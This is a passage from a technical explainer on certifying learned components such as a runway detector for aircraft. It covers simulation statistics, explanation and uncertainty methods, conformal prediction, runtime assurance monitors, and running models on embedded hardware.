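Delseny and colleagues suggest making the components differ in their training data, type of model, software framework, sensors or hardware. Each difference protects against particular faults. Different hardware does not help if all the models learned from the same mislabelled images. Delseny and colleagues consider it difficult to show that learned components are different enough, partly because engineers tend to use machine learning where no conventional method performs as well. It is better to pair a camera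 with an independent source such as satellite navigation, which fog does not affect, than with a second camera. The argument for redundancy is strongest where engineers can name the likely common causes of failure and explain why each one would leave at least one component working.

Simulation can supply far more trials than flight testing, and developers can use it to fill the empty boxes in an ODD. But even 1.5 million independent simulated encounters without a failure, as many as in the ACAS Xu tests, would only support an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ on the probability of failure per encounter.

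Developers can estimate lower probabilities with methods that concentrate on rare events. Stefani and colleagues cite work by Höhndorf and colleagues that combines one such method, subset simulation, with a statistical model of how ODD parameters depend on each other. Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. In a collision-avoidance test, the program might first find the tenth of encounters in which the aircraft pass closest, then generate more encounters like those and again select the closest tenth. Nine such steps reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 runs per step, the estimate takes roughly 10,000 runs.

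The method needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. Passing distance is a natural choice for collision avoidance. A measure may be harder to define for a runway detector, because a tiny change to the input can abruptly change an image classifier's output, and the runs just before a failure may look normal.

The estimate also depends on how well the simulator represents reality. If the simulator leaves out a hazard that causes a failure on one approach in 100,000, no number of runs will reveal it, and a calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ will be too low by a factor of at least 10,000. Engineers can check a simulator more easily when the inputs are distances and speeds than when they are camera images, which also have to reproduce light, weather and sensor defects.

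## Explanations, uncertainty estimates and runtime monitors

No test campaign or proof yet covers every situation a runway detector may encounter, so it will make some errors in service. Developers can try to find out why the detector gives a particular answer, estimate how much to trust that answer, or design the surrounding system so that a wrong answer does no harm.

### Who needs an explanation

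Vidot and colleagues expect four people to want explanations of a learned component, at different times and for different purposes.

| Person | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | During development | Finding the cause of a wrong answer so as to correct the data or the training |
| Authority | Before approval, and after a problem in flight | Gaining confidence that the model performs its intended function |
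| Pilot | In flight, often within seconds | Deciding whether to act on one answer |
| Accident investigator | Afterwards, with time to spare | Establishing why the model gave the answer it did |

An explanation should suit its audience and reflect how the model really produced its output. These aims can conflict. A log of every multiplication in the network would be accurate but useless to a pilot. A pilot could read a highlighted patch of the image in a second, but the patch may have little to do with the calculation. Investigators have the easiest task in one respect, because if the aircraft recorded its camera frames, they can run them through the frozen network again, reproduce the error and alter the frames until it disappears.

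### LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) treats the model as a black box. It makes many variants of one input by hiding parts of it, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, using the formula's weights as the explanation.

Suppose LIME divides an approach image into only two parts, the runway markings and the surrounding grass, and the detector gives these scores for "runway":

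| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Markings only | 0.3 |
| Grass only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If all four images count equally, the best linear fit is 0.125 + 0.25*m* + 0.45*g*, where *m* is 1 if the markings are visible, *g* is 1 if the grass is visible, and each is 0 otherwise. The grass has the larger weight, which should worry the designer.

The formula gives 0.825 for the full image instead of 0.9, because it cannot represent the two parts reinforcing each other. Tambon and colleagues advise discarding an explanation when such errors are large. But a small error doesn't show that the explanation is correct, because each method uses its own set of variants, and two formulas that both fit well can give different reasons.

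SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings fairly among its players. It averages what each part adds to the score over every possible order of the parts. The markings add 0.1 if they come first and 0.4 if they come after the grass, so their share is 0.25. The grass adds 0.3 or 0.6, so its share is 0.45. The shares add up to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. They match LIME's weights here because there are only two parts, but the methods generally differ on larger problems. With 20 parts there are more than a million combinations to score, so SHAP has to approximate the shares.

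The results of both methods depend on what replaces the hidden part of the image. Covering the grass with a grey patch produces an image that no camera would take, and the detector may be reacting to the patch. Vidot and colleagues cite Fong and Vedaldi, who prefer changes that resemble natural effects, such as blur.

A related method called LORE works on inputs such as distances and speeds, but not on images. It produces rules that explain a decision, together with the smallest input changes that would reverse it. An engineer could compare a rule such as "intruder near and approaching from the left, so turn right" with a written requirement.

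### Saliency maps and the randomisation tests

A saliency map highlights the pixels that contributed most to an answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the class score at each pixel. Other methods modify the gradient to produce a cleaner picture.

Saliency maps that look cleaner can still mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map can't help anyone debug a model unless it depends on what the model has learned. To test this, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. The networks included small ones for digits and clothing, as well as Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier.

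| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Response of the class score to each pixel | The map changes |
| GradCAM | Response of the class score to the last convolutional layer | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU | The map barely changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Product of GradCAM and guided backpropagation | The map barely changes |
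| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradient, or an average of gradients, multiplied by the input values | The signs change, but the object's outline remains visible |

A second test used networks trained to memorise shuffled labels. These networks reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

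The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses neither a model nor training data. This is a particular danger for runway images, because such a map would trace the runway's long, straight, high-contrast edges even if the runway detector had relied on the grass.

Later work has qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the original tests and found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to the weights. A method that fails on ordinary photographs is therefore suspect, but it may still be suitable for some other tasks.

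Passing proves even less, because a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would easily pass the first test, since new weights would give a new pattern. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer type of image model and took the low similarity between maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights. The pictures with several objects are a better check, because the designer knows in advance which object the map should highlight. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both randomisation tests from classifiers to object detectors, which are closer to what an aircraft would use to find a runway.

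### Explanations as a substitute for traceability

Explanations have proved useful for debugging. Tambon and colleagues describe a detector for electric charging posts that sometimes missed them. Saliency maps showed that it was responding to pedestrians in the background, so the developers added training images of pedestrians with no charging post. Tambon and colleagues think it is more realistic in the short term to judge explanations by this kind of practical benefit than by how faithfully they reflect the model's "reasons", for which there is no universal measure.

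Traceability supports the claim that the software implements every requirement and does nothing else. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, as designers normally use them, support a much smaller claim, because each explains one answer at a time. In the gear-warning example, a coverage report exposed the forgotten maintenance flag even though no one suspected it was there. An explanation would have exposed it only if someone happened to explain an input with the flag set. Similarly, the designer of a runway detector can explain 10,000 answers without learning what the detector will do with the next image.

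The nearest equivalent to a trace may be a method by Koh and Liang that links an answer to training images instead of pixels. It estimates which images, if removed from the training set, would most reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. The dataset acts as part of the specification, so this connects the model's behaviour to something developers can review. If the most influential images for a wrong answer are mislabelled, the designer has found a defect and its source. But the link is a statistical estimate for one answer, and it doesn't trace that answer to a requirement.

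For a pilot, a poor explanation may be worse than none. A map that outlines the runway looks like confirmation even when the calculated position is 30 metres off, and the pilot has little time to question it on final approach. A reliable estimate of the error would probably be more useful.

### Estimating uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself. A noisy camera or thick fog, for example, limits what any model could determine from an image, and more training images won't help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few training examples, so many different models fit them equally well.

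A network can learn to estimate the first kind by producing two numbers, a prediction *f* and an expected error σ. For a true value *y*, training then minimises the average of

(*y* − *f*)² / (2σ²) + log σ.

If the prediction is 4 pixels off, this loss is 8 for σ = 1, about 1.9 for σ = 4 and about 3.0 for σ = 20. The loss is therefore lowest when σ matches the network's usual error, and it rises if σ is too small (overconfident) or too large (vague). The formula assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, an assumption often made for convenience.

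Developers can estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble of networks, as Developer B did for the sine function, and measuring how much their answers differ. Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar estimate from a single network by running it several times with randomly chosen units switched off. Both methods require several runs per image, which is a burden for an aircraft computer, but researchers have proposed approximations that need only one. Neither method offers a guarantee, because the networks can agree on a wrong answer.

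### Calibration

Classifiers usually convert their scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, but these numbers are not necessarily accurate probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 0.9 confidence are correct.

Developers can improve calibration after training without changing the network. In temperature scaling, they divide all the scores by a number *T* before converting them to confidences, and choose *T* to fit a separate set of labelled images. If two classes score 4 and 2, the confidence in the first is 0.88 without scaling and 0.73 with *T* = 2. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's answer doesn't change.

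Calibration is measured on average, so a well-calibrated detector can still be overconfident in some conditions. Suppose a detector reports 0.9 confidence on each of 1,000 images and gets 900 right, which is perfect calibration. It might get 855 of 900 right in clear weather but only 45 of 100 in fog. A pilot in fog would then see 90% confidence from a detector that is wrong more than half the time.

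A calibrated score can also be useless for spotting errors. A model that is right on 98% of images and always reports 0.98 is calibrated, but its score never distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Tambon and colleagues therefore describe two further measures that depend on a chosen confidence threshold. The remaining error rate is the share of all images on which the model is confident and wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share on which it is confident and right. If 5 of 1,000 images give confident errors and 900 give confident correct answers, the rates are 0.5% and 90%, and the system must do without an answer on the other 95. System engineers can use these figures more directly than a calibration score.

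Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of calibration for models that return a position, such as runway detectors. More generally, uncertainty estimates tend to get worse when conditions move away from the training data, which is when an independent check is most valuable. *GURU* (2026), which concerns automation for mission-critical engineering, cites 2019 experiments by Ovadia and colleagues on this decline and concludes that calibrated uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient.

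### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does provide a guarantee, and it works with any model. For a runway detector, the steps are as follows:

1. Set aside *n* labelled images that played no part in training, and record the detector's error on each in pixels.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate α.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
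4. For each new image, report the detector's position plus or minus *q*.

The true position then lies within the reported range with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 images and α = 1%, *k* is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 6 pixels, the range extends 6 pixels on either side of the predicted position.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it ranks among the lowest 990 is at least 99%. The proof does not depend on the network's size, design or training.

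The guarantee assumes that the images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive video frames violate this assumption, and a new camera, a new airport or a change of season can too. The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If 1% of approaches are in fog, the detector could miss on every one of them and still satisfy the 99% figure. Developers can calibrate separately for fog, but they then need enough foggy images, and the onboard system needs a reliable way to recognise fog.

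The probability also averages over possible sets of 999 images, and about 7% of such sets would give a range that contains the true position less than 98.5% of the time. Small miss rates require large samples because the range becomes unlimited if α is below 1/(*n* + 1). A miss rate of 10⁻⁵ needs at least 99,999 images, and 10⁻⁹ needs about a billion. Conformal prediction therefore has much the same limits as any other test on sampled data. Its main benefit is that other parts of the system can use the error range, for example by rejecting an answer when the range is too wide. The simple version above gives every image the same range, but dividing each error by the network's own estimate σ makes the range wider for difficult images.

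### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag inputs on which the model should not be trusted. The simplest one rejects an image when the classifier's highest confidence is low. This often fails, because confidence can grow as an input moves away from the training data. In many networks, the gap between two class scores grows in proportion to the distance. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, while a gap of 20 gives more than 0.99999999. Researchers have proved that ReLU networks can be overconfident in this way.

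Other detectors examine the network's internal values. One method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the normal spread in each direction, to measure how far these values are from those typical of each class. Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Vidot and colleagues describe, finds the most similar training images at every layer and checks whether their labels agree with the network's answer. It then compares the amount of disagreement with that on a separate calibration set, a kind of comparison that conformal methods also use. If only 3 of 1,000 calibration images show more disagreement, the credibility of the answer is 0.003, and the system can reject it.

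All these detectors produce a number, and developers must choose the threshold for raising an alarm. Developers can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary images. The rate of missed detections is much harder to estimate because there is no agreed dataset that covers everything unlike the training data.

Researchers usually work around this by choosing a second dataset. They might train a classifier on MNIST's handwritten digits, then count how often the detector rejects images from notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. Tambon and colleagues accept that such tests help compare detectors but find that the tests cannot show how a detector will perform in service. The score depends heavily on the choice of second dataset, and few researchers had tested detectors in real safety-critical settings. Tambon and colleagues consider a guarantee on missed detections essential for certification,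 but they found no such guarantee.

The unusual inputs that matter to a runway detector are also much subtler than letters among digits. They include a taxiway that resembles a runway, a runway closed for repairs, and a familiar runway seen through a wet lens. If a developer tested 3,000 independent examples of one such hazard without a miss, the result would support a missed-detection rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, but only for that hazard.

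Even a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs would let some errors through. If a model is wrong on 2% of ordinary test images, the detector would accept those images because they are in distribution.

### From a camera frame to the fallback

A runtime monitor can avoid this problem by checking what the system does instead of how familiar the input looks. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines runtime monitoring as observing a system in operation to determine whether it satisfies stated specifications. This resembles formal verification, except that the monitor checks only the situations that actually occur.

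Run-time assurance, in which a simple controller guards a complex one, goes back to the Simplex architecture of the late 1990s. In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM published a standard for using it in unmanned aircraft, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also suit parts of crewed aircraft.

Suppose a drone steers towards a runway using a learned detector. Under F3269, the design might work like this:

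1. The camera frame goes to the runway detector, which produces a position for the steering, and to an out-of-distribution detector, which produces a novelty score. Neither component has conventional assurance.
2. An input manager receives the novelty score, along with data from satellite navigation and other sensors. It rejects impossible values and checks independent measurements against each other, for instance whether the change in position fits the measured speed.
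3. A safety monitor compares the drone's distance from the approach path, and the novelty score, with set thresholds.
4. While both are acceptable, a switch passes on the steering commands that use the learned detector. If either exceeds its threshold, the monitor orders the switch to use a recovery function, here a conventional program that abandons the landing and climbs away.
5. The monitor may later return control to the learned function if the drone is back within limits.

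The threshold must leave time for recovery. If the drone can drift at 3 metres per second and needs 4 seconds to detect the problem and stop drifting, it may travel another 12 metres. To keep it within 40 metres of the path, with 10 metres allowed for navigation error, the monitor must act when the drone is 18 metres from the path.

A tight threshold also causes false alarms. If normal deviations have a standard deviation of 6 metres, 0.27% of readings exceed 18 metres. With 60 independent readings per approach, about 15% of normal approaches would end in an unnecessary climb. Requiring several high readings in a row would reduce false alarms but delay real ones. ASTM requires designers to account for all such delays and recommends that they set an acceptable false-alarm rate.

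### Certifying only the monitor and the fallback

Collins Aerospace argues for this approach in a 2020 slide deck, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, saying that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly but the architecture keeps this from affecting safety. Tambon and colleagues report a similar proposal in which only the fault-recovery system needs certification, and they add that the monitor must be easier to certify than the model. The approach is also commercially attractive because a manufacturer could update the learned component after approval with fewer changes to the certification.

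An automatic system on US Air Force F-16 fighters shows that runtime monitoring can work. It takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear. ASTM uses this as an example, treating the pilot as the function that lacks assurance. Nobody can specify or trace a pilot's decisions, any more than a machine-learning model's, but a program can compare the flight path with a terrain map.

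Certifying "only the monitor" is still a considerable task. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), members of the group revising the standard, write in *ASTM F3269* that the components guarding a function need the same assurance level the function would otherwise have needed. For a level A function, the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must therefore all reach level A. This is feasible when the monitor compares a distance with a limit, because engineers can write that requirement, trace it to code and test it conventionally.

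A learned out-of-distribution detector fails this condition because its weights are no more traceable than those of the model it monitors. The input manager can check that the novelty score is between 0 and 1, but not that it is correct. The detector may still be useful for triggering the fallback earlier, but the safety argument cannot depend on it without new evidence.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) calls for assurance that no failure of the learned component can cause the monitor to fail. For example, if both run on the same processor, a network that takes too long on one frame could delay the monitor. Any processing steps the two components share may also need to meet the monitor's higher assurance level.

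The failures the monitor can detect depend on what else it can measure. Satellite navigation may reveal a 40-metre deviation but not a 2-metre one, so this monitor could protect an approach but not the last seconds before touchdown. If the second source were accurate enough to catch every dangerous error, the camera could still add precision within the safe limits or smoother control, but safety would depend on the second source. Some tasks have no second source; for example, no simple calculation will reveal a dent in a fuselage that an inspection model has missed.

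A detector that fails on one approach in 1,000 needs a monitor that misses no more than one failure in a million to reach 10⁻⁹. If developers have to estimate the monitor's success rate statistically, they must test it on about 3 million real failures without a miss to show this. A conventional monitor avoids this testing only where analysis shows that it will detect every dangerous deviation within a defined set of conditions.

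Under F3269, designers work out where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and where at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. They may use the system only where the two overlap. If monitors cover 97% of the intended operations and recovery functions cover 98%, the overlap could be as low as 95%. Nagarajan and colleagues state that designers must cover the remaining operations with new monitors or recovery functions, or prohibit them.

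A recovery function may perform less well than the model, as long as it is safe. An aircraft can safely abandon a landing and climb away at 500 feet, and a program that transcribes radio messages can ask the controller to repeat an instruction. After touchdown on a short runway, or with an almost empty battery, climbing away may be more dangerous than continuing. Even a safe fallback adds risk if it is used often, because every abandoned landing adds workload and traffic. ASTM therefore advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed function, and the manufacturer still has to show that the model rarely fails.

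## Running the trained model on target hardware

Most of the evidence so far concerns a model on a developer's workstation. An aircraft runs a compiled version of the model, with converted weights, on a computer that has limited memory and must produce every answer by a deadline. Vidot and colleagues call this problem "embeddability" and leave it out of their survey. Tambon and colleagues exclude hardware because hardware errors do not necessarily originate in the learned model. An applicant still has to show that the program on the aircraft behaves like the model the developers tested.

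The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 separates design from implementation in its W-shaped process, with a written description of the trained model between them. This description must be precise enough to serve as the specification for the embedded program. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), the program must preserve the model's semantics, which it does if it implements the description and still meets every performance requirement that the trained model met, such as a limit on the average error.

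### Exporting the model

Developers train a model in a framework such as PyTorch or Keras, then export it to a format that other tools can read. The most widely supported format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which defines a graph of operations, standard data types and built-in operators such as convolution.

Export can change what the model computes, because frameworks sometimes use the same word for different calculations. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives an example in max pooling, a layer that shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window. For a row with the values 1, 7 and 2 and a window two values wide, Keras can pad the row on the right, so the windows are (1, 7) and (2) and the results are 7 and 2. PyTorch pads both sides, so the windows are (1) and (7, 2) and the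 results are 1 and 7. A converter must add a separate padding step to reproduce one framework's result in the other.

Gauffriau and colleagues preferred the NNEF format because its specification defines almost every operation exactly and people can read its graph as text. Valot and colleagues chose ONNX for its wide support, although some of its operator definitions lack critical details. They also found that ONNX does not define what happens when a result is too large for its number format. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so 127 + 1 might stay at 127 in one implementation and wrap round to −128 in another.

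An applicant needs an exact definition of every operator and evidence that the exporter applied it correctly. Valot and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for a converter: tool qualification, enough experience in service, or a review of the model before and after conversion.

### A safety profile for ONNX

A working group called SONNX is trying to remove the ambiguities by defining a restricted version of ONNX for safety-related systems. Jenn (2026) presented the group's aims and first results in a conference talk, *SONNX*.

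An offshoot of this work, the software repository *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, shows how such a profile could lead to code. Its developers first describe each operator in words, formulas and examples. They then write a mathematical specification and a more detailed version that works on C data structures. They use the proof tool Why3 to show that the detailed version satisfies the specification, and extract C code from the detailed version.

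The proofs hold for every input the specification allows, but the repository covers only a subset of the operators. Its only complete network specification is for logistic regression, which is far simpler than an image classifier. The compiler that turns the C code into machine instructions needs its own evidence.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) calls the safety profile promising but says its practical value depends on qualified import and export tools and code generators. The estimator's developers instead used standard ONNX, modelled the algorithm in Scade (a design tool for critical software) and extracted the model's weights into a separate file.

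### Optimising the graph

Deployment tools usually rewrite the exported graph to make it run faster. If one step multiplies by 0.5 and the next by 0.4, a tool can replace both with one multiplication by 0.2. The mathematical function stays the same, but the computer now rounds once instead of twice, and 0.2 does not appear in the exported file. An assessor therefore needs a record of each rewrite and a reason to believe it is correct.

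Mainstream tools rarely provide this. Gauffriau and colleagues explain that most of them interpret the model at run time, choose which processor handles each part, and may change the number format during execution. The researchers consider these black-box tools suitable for ordinary products but not for highly critical ones.

Tools meant for embedded systems can also require changes to the model. In Valot and colleagues' experiments, the engineers had to modify the exported models before the code generators would accept them. None of the generators supported LSTM layers, which process a sequence of inputs, so the team rebuilt one network by hand in Scade.

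### Quantisation and a close decision

Developers usually train models with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantisation replaces these with numbers that have fewer bits, often 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the memory. The 138 million parameters of VGG16 would then take 138 megabytes instead of 552.

The following made-up classifier chooses between a runway and a taxiway by adding two weights for each class, with both inputs equal to 1. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest tenth.

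| Class | Original weights | Original score | Rounded weights | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 0.34, 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Taxiway | 0.46, 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9 |

The answer changes from runway to taxiway, although no weight changed by more than 0.04. Eight bits give much finer steps, about 0.008 for weights between −1 and 1, but a real network adds many more terms. With 1,000 such weights and every input equal to 1, the rounding errors would typically add up to about 0.07, because most of them cancel, but could reach 3.9 in the worst case.

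So a robustness proof about the original model may not apply to the embedded one. If the conversion can change each score by up to *e*, the gap between the winning score and the next can shrink by up to 2*e*, and the proof carries over only if it established a gap larger than that. In the example, *e* is 0.08 and the gap is 0.06, so the proof does not carry over. The developer also needs a value of *e* that holds for every input in the region, and testing gives one only for the inputs tested. Alternatively, the developer can verify the quantised network itself, including its rounding.

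### How much difference is acceptable

An embedded program could reproduce the trained model's outputs bit for bit, but Valot and colleagues consider this very costly. Engineers would have to reverse-engineer the training framework, and the result would apply to only one version of it. Repeating every check on the aircraft's computer is also possible. They propose a third method:

1. Work out how much room the trained model leaves below each error limit. If its largest error is 0.55 and the limit is 1.0, the implementation may add up to 0.45.
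2. Calculate the largest change in output, ε, that cannot use up the room for any requirement.
3. Run the trained and embedded models on the same inputs and check that their outputs never differ by more than ε.

The team tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight from sensor readings. The tightest requirement was that the network explain at least 83% of the variation in the true weights. It explained 84.1%, from which they calculated an ε of 0.008. The table shows the largest differences over 4,288 test samples.

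| Number format | Computer | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Embedded PowerPC | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | Server | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | Server | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit "bfloat", with fewer digits of precision | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | Server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | Server | 0.002 | Yes |
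| 12-bit integer | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | Server | 0.03 | No |

The tolerance ε of 0.008 may be too generous. The formula behind it uses the model's average signed error, 0.017, which is correct if the implementation shifts every output by the same amount. In the worst case, the implementation would push each output further from the truth, and the formula would need the average absolute error, 0.053. That would reduce ε to about 0.003 and make 16-bit floating point borderline. The 32-bit program on the PowerPC would still pass easily.

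The number of samples also limits the conclusion. If the 4,288 samples were independent, finding no excessive differences would support an upper limit of about 0.07% on how often they occur. Engineers could run step 3 on millions of inputs, however, because it does not need labels. Valot and colleagues suggest that future research might prove a value of ε instead of estimating it from samples.

### Generating and compiling the code

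*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents a generator that turns a trained network into C code for critical systems. The generated code has a block for each layer, runs the blocks in a fixed order and reserves all memory in advance. Engineers therefore know before the flight how much memory the program needs. A reviewer can also trace each block to a layer in the model description, but the weights in that description still do not trace to any requirement.

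A code generator can introduce errors into the aircraft's software, so it would face stricter tool qualification than a verifier unless someone checks the generated code.

The compiler can change the results again by reordering additions. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A detector that reports a runway only when the sum is above 100 would report one in the second case but not the first. Valot and colleagues avoided such effects by switching off compiler optimisation, though this usually makes a program slower.

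### Worst-case execution time

Even a correct runway position is useless if it arrives too late for the aircraft to use. The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time a program can take on a given processor for any permitted input. Measurements alone cannot establish it, because tests may not trigger the slowest combination of events. Analysis tools such as OTAWA instead calculate an upper bound on the WCET from the compiled code and a model of the processor.

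Neural networks suit timing analysis in one respect, because their loops run a fixed number of times whatever the image shows. Most of the uncertainty comes from the hardware. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) used Patmos, a processor built for predictable timing, to run the controller of a model racing car, which had to produce an output every 100 milliseconds. Even on this processor, the developers needed a special library to avoid ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Without the library, the timing analysis was inaccurate and could not guarantee the deadline.

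Timing is harder to guarantee on processors with several cores because the cores compete for shared memory. A program that reads memory a million times, at 10 nanoseconds per read, spends 10 milliseconds reading. If four cores divide the work equally, each makes 250,000 reads. But each read may have to wait for the other three cores and take 40 nanoseconds, so in the worst case the reading still takes 10 milliseconds.

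*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) divides a network based on the image classifier GoogLeNet among four cores. The generator fixes in advance which core runs each layer and when the cores exchange data. The calculated bound on execution time fell by only 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles, because two early convolution layers, which the team did not split, account for 83% of the work. The bound for the part of the network with parallel branches fell by 46%.

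Measurements on a four-core Texas Instruments chip showed a gain of 8% overall and only 31% in the parallel part. The cores interfered heavily with each other while loading the input. One later layer was far slower in one of ten runs than in the other nine, which shows why a few measurements are weak evidence about the worst case.

Neither set of figures gives a worst-case execution time (WCET) for that chip. OTAWA had no model of the chip's processor, so the team calculated the bounds for a different ARM chip. They also did not analyze interference, and instead added a margin to each calculated time to account for it. An applicant would have to justify the size of that margin.

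Graphics processors (GPUs) can be much faster but are even harder to analyse. A GPU runs thousands of small tasks at once, and its internal scheduler decides their order. Manufacturers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to build a timing model. If tasks add to a shared total as they finish, the result can vary from run to run because the order of the additions affects rounding. Gauffriau and colleagues note that programmers would find it hard to reproduce the optimisations in the manufacturers' libraries. They still propose an implementation on an NVIDIA Xavier board and believe this implementation could comply with DO-178C with some effort.

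### An open accelerator

Developers can also use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they can configure. If a network runs partly on an FPGA and partly on an ordinary processor, the hardware standard DO-254 applies to the FPGA part and DO-178C applies to the processor part.

In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) studied the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), an FPGA design that multiplies matrices in 16-by-16 blocks. The VTA appealed to them because its full hardware description is public, which allows detailed analysis. Its original compiler, TVM, was the obstacle to certification because it transforms a network so many times that developers struggle to trace the result, and it gives them little control over the process.

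The team therefore wrote a new compiler that pads each matrix, splits it into blocks and converts the blocks to binary files. The compiler saves the result of each step so that a reviewer can check each one separately. It also fixes the implementation in advance, which makes execution time more predictable.

The compiler was tested on LeNet-5, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, using two simulators. The accelerator needed 2,972 cycles for the matrix multiplications, compared with an estimated minimum of 47,552 on a modern processor. All the calculations together took 6,358 cycles, or 9.8 microseconds at an assumed clock speed of 650 MHz.

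That time excludes moving data to and from memory and the main processor's work between some layers. Both would matter more for a larger network. The default on-chip memory holds 262,144 weights, so running VGG16 would require loading its weights in more than 500 batches. The simple conversion from images to matrices also uses extra memory. In LeNet-5's first layer, it turns 1,024 pixels into a matrix of 19,600 values.

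The simulated outputs were correct to the last bit, which Faure-Gignoux and colleagues describe as proof that the compilation is correct. The result is good evidence for this network and the inputs they ran, but not for the compiler in general. The accelerator uses 8-bit inputs and weights, and they do not report how this affects the network's accuracy.

The team has not yet formally verified the hardware design or automated the connection between layers. The code is public, so other groups can test it. An outside check would be particularly useful because Claire Pagetti of ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, contributed to this study as well as to both ACETONE papers and the work by Gauffriau and by Valot.

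## Assurance cases that combine separate kinds of evidence

A manufacturer might have test results, robustness proofs, data statistics, explanations, a runtime monitor and a timing analysis for its runway detector. An assessor would still have to judge whether together they show that the detector is safe. Tambon and colleagues found that researchers mostly study robustness, uncertainty, explainability and verification separately, so the literature offers little help with combining the evidence.

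Their research agenda starts with how these fields affect each other. Adversarial training, networks that predict their own error and Monte Carlo dropout all change how a model learns. Researchers had already combined the last two, but nobody had investigated adding adversarial training. Robustness may also help explainability, since saliency maps could become clearer if irrelevant details no longer change the answer, but robust networks need more capacity, which makes them harder to interpret.

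Tambon and colleagues also want guarantees for more than robustness. A guarantee for out-of-distribution detection requires a formal definition of the inputs the detector should reject, and researchers did not have one. Explanations often have no known right answer to compare with, so the review suggests looking for "pseudo-oracles", such as independently built programs whose disagreement signals a fault. Developer B's ten sine networks worked this way.

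Tambon and colleagues also call for realistic safety-critical use cases and for companies to share data and constraints with universities. In the short term, they think adapting methods to one industrial partner at a time is more realistic than developing uniform safety standards. Their long-term goal is a framework with clear criteria covering all these properties.

### What the direct-certification papers proposed

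Only 14 of the papers in the review tried to describe a whole certification process. Several of them used structured safety arguments, which engineers already write for conventional systems. Fujino and colleagues, for example, divided their argument into layers, one of which specified what the system should do in states such as normal operation and emergency.

Another proposal examined how to adapt ISO 26262. The two main obstacles it identified were that training data do not fully specify a function and that people cannot interpret the resulting model. The standard also assumes stable components, but a network's weights change whenever developers retrain it. The proposal recommended measuring how well the training data cover the task and avoiding systems that consist of a single learned model from sensor to actuator. In an aircraft, for example, a network could find the runway while conventional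 code steers.

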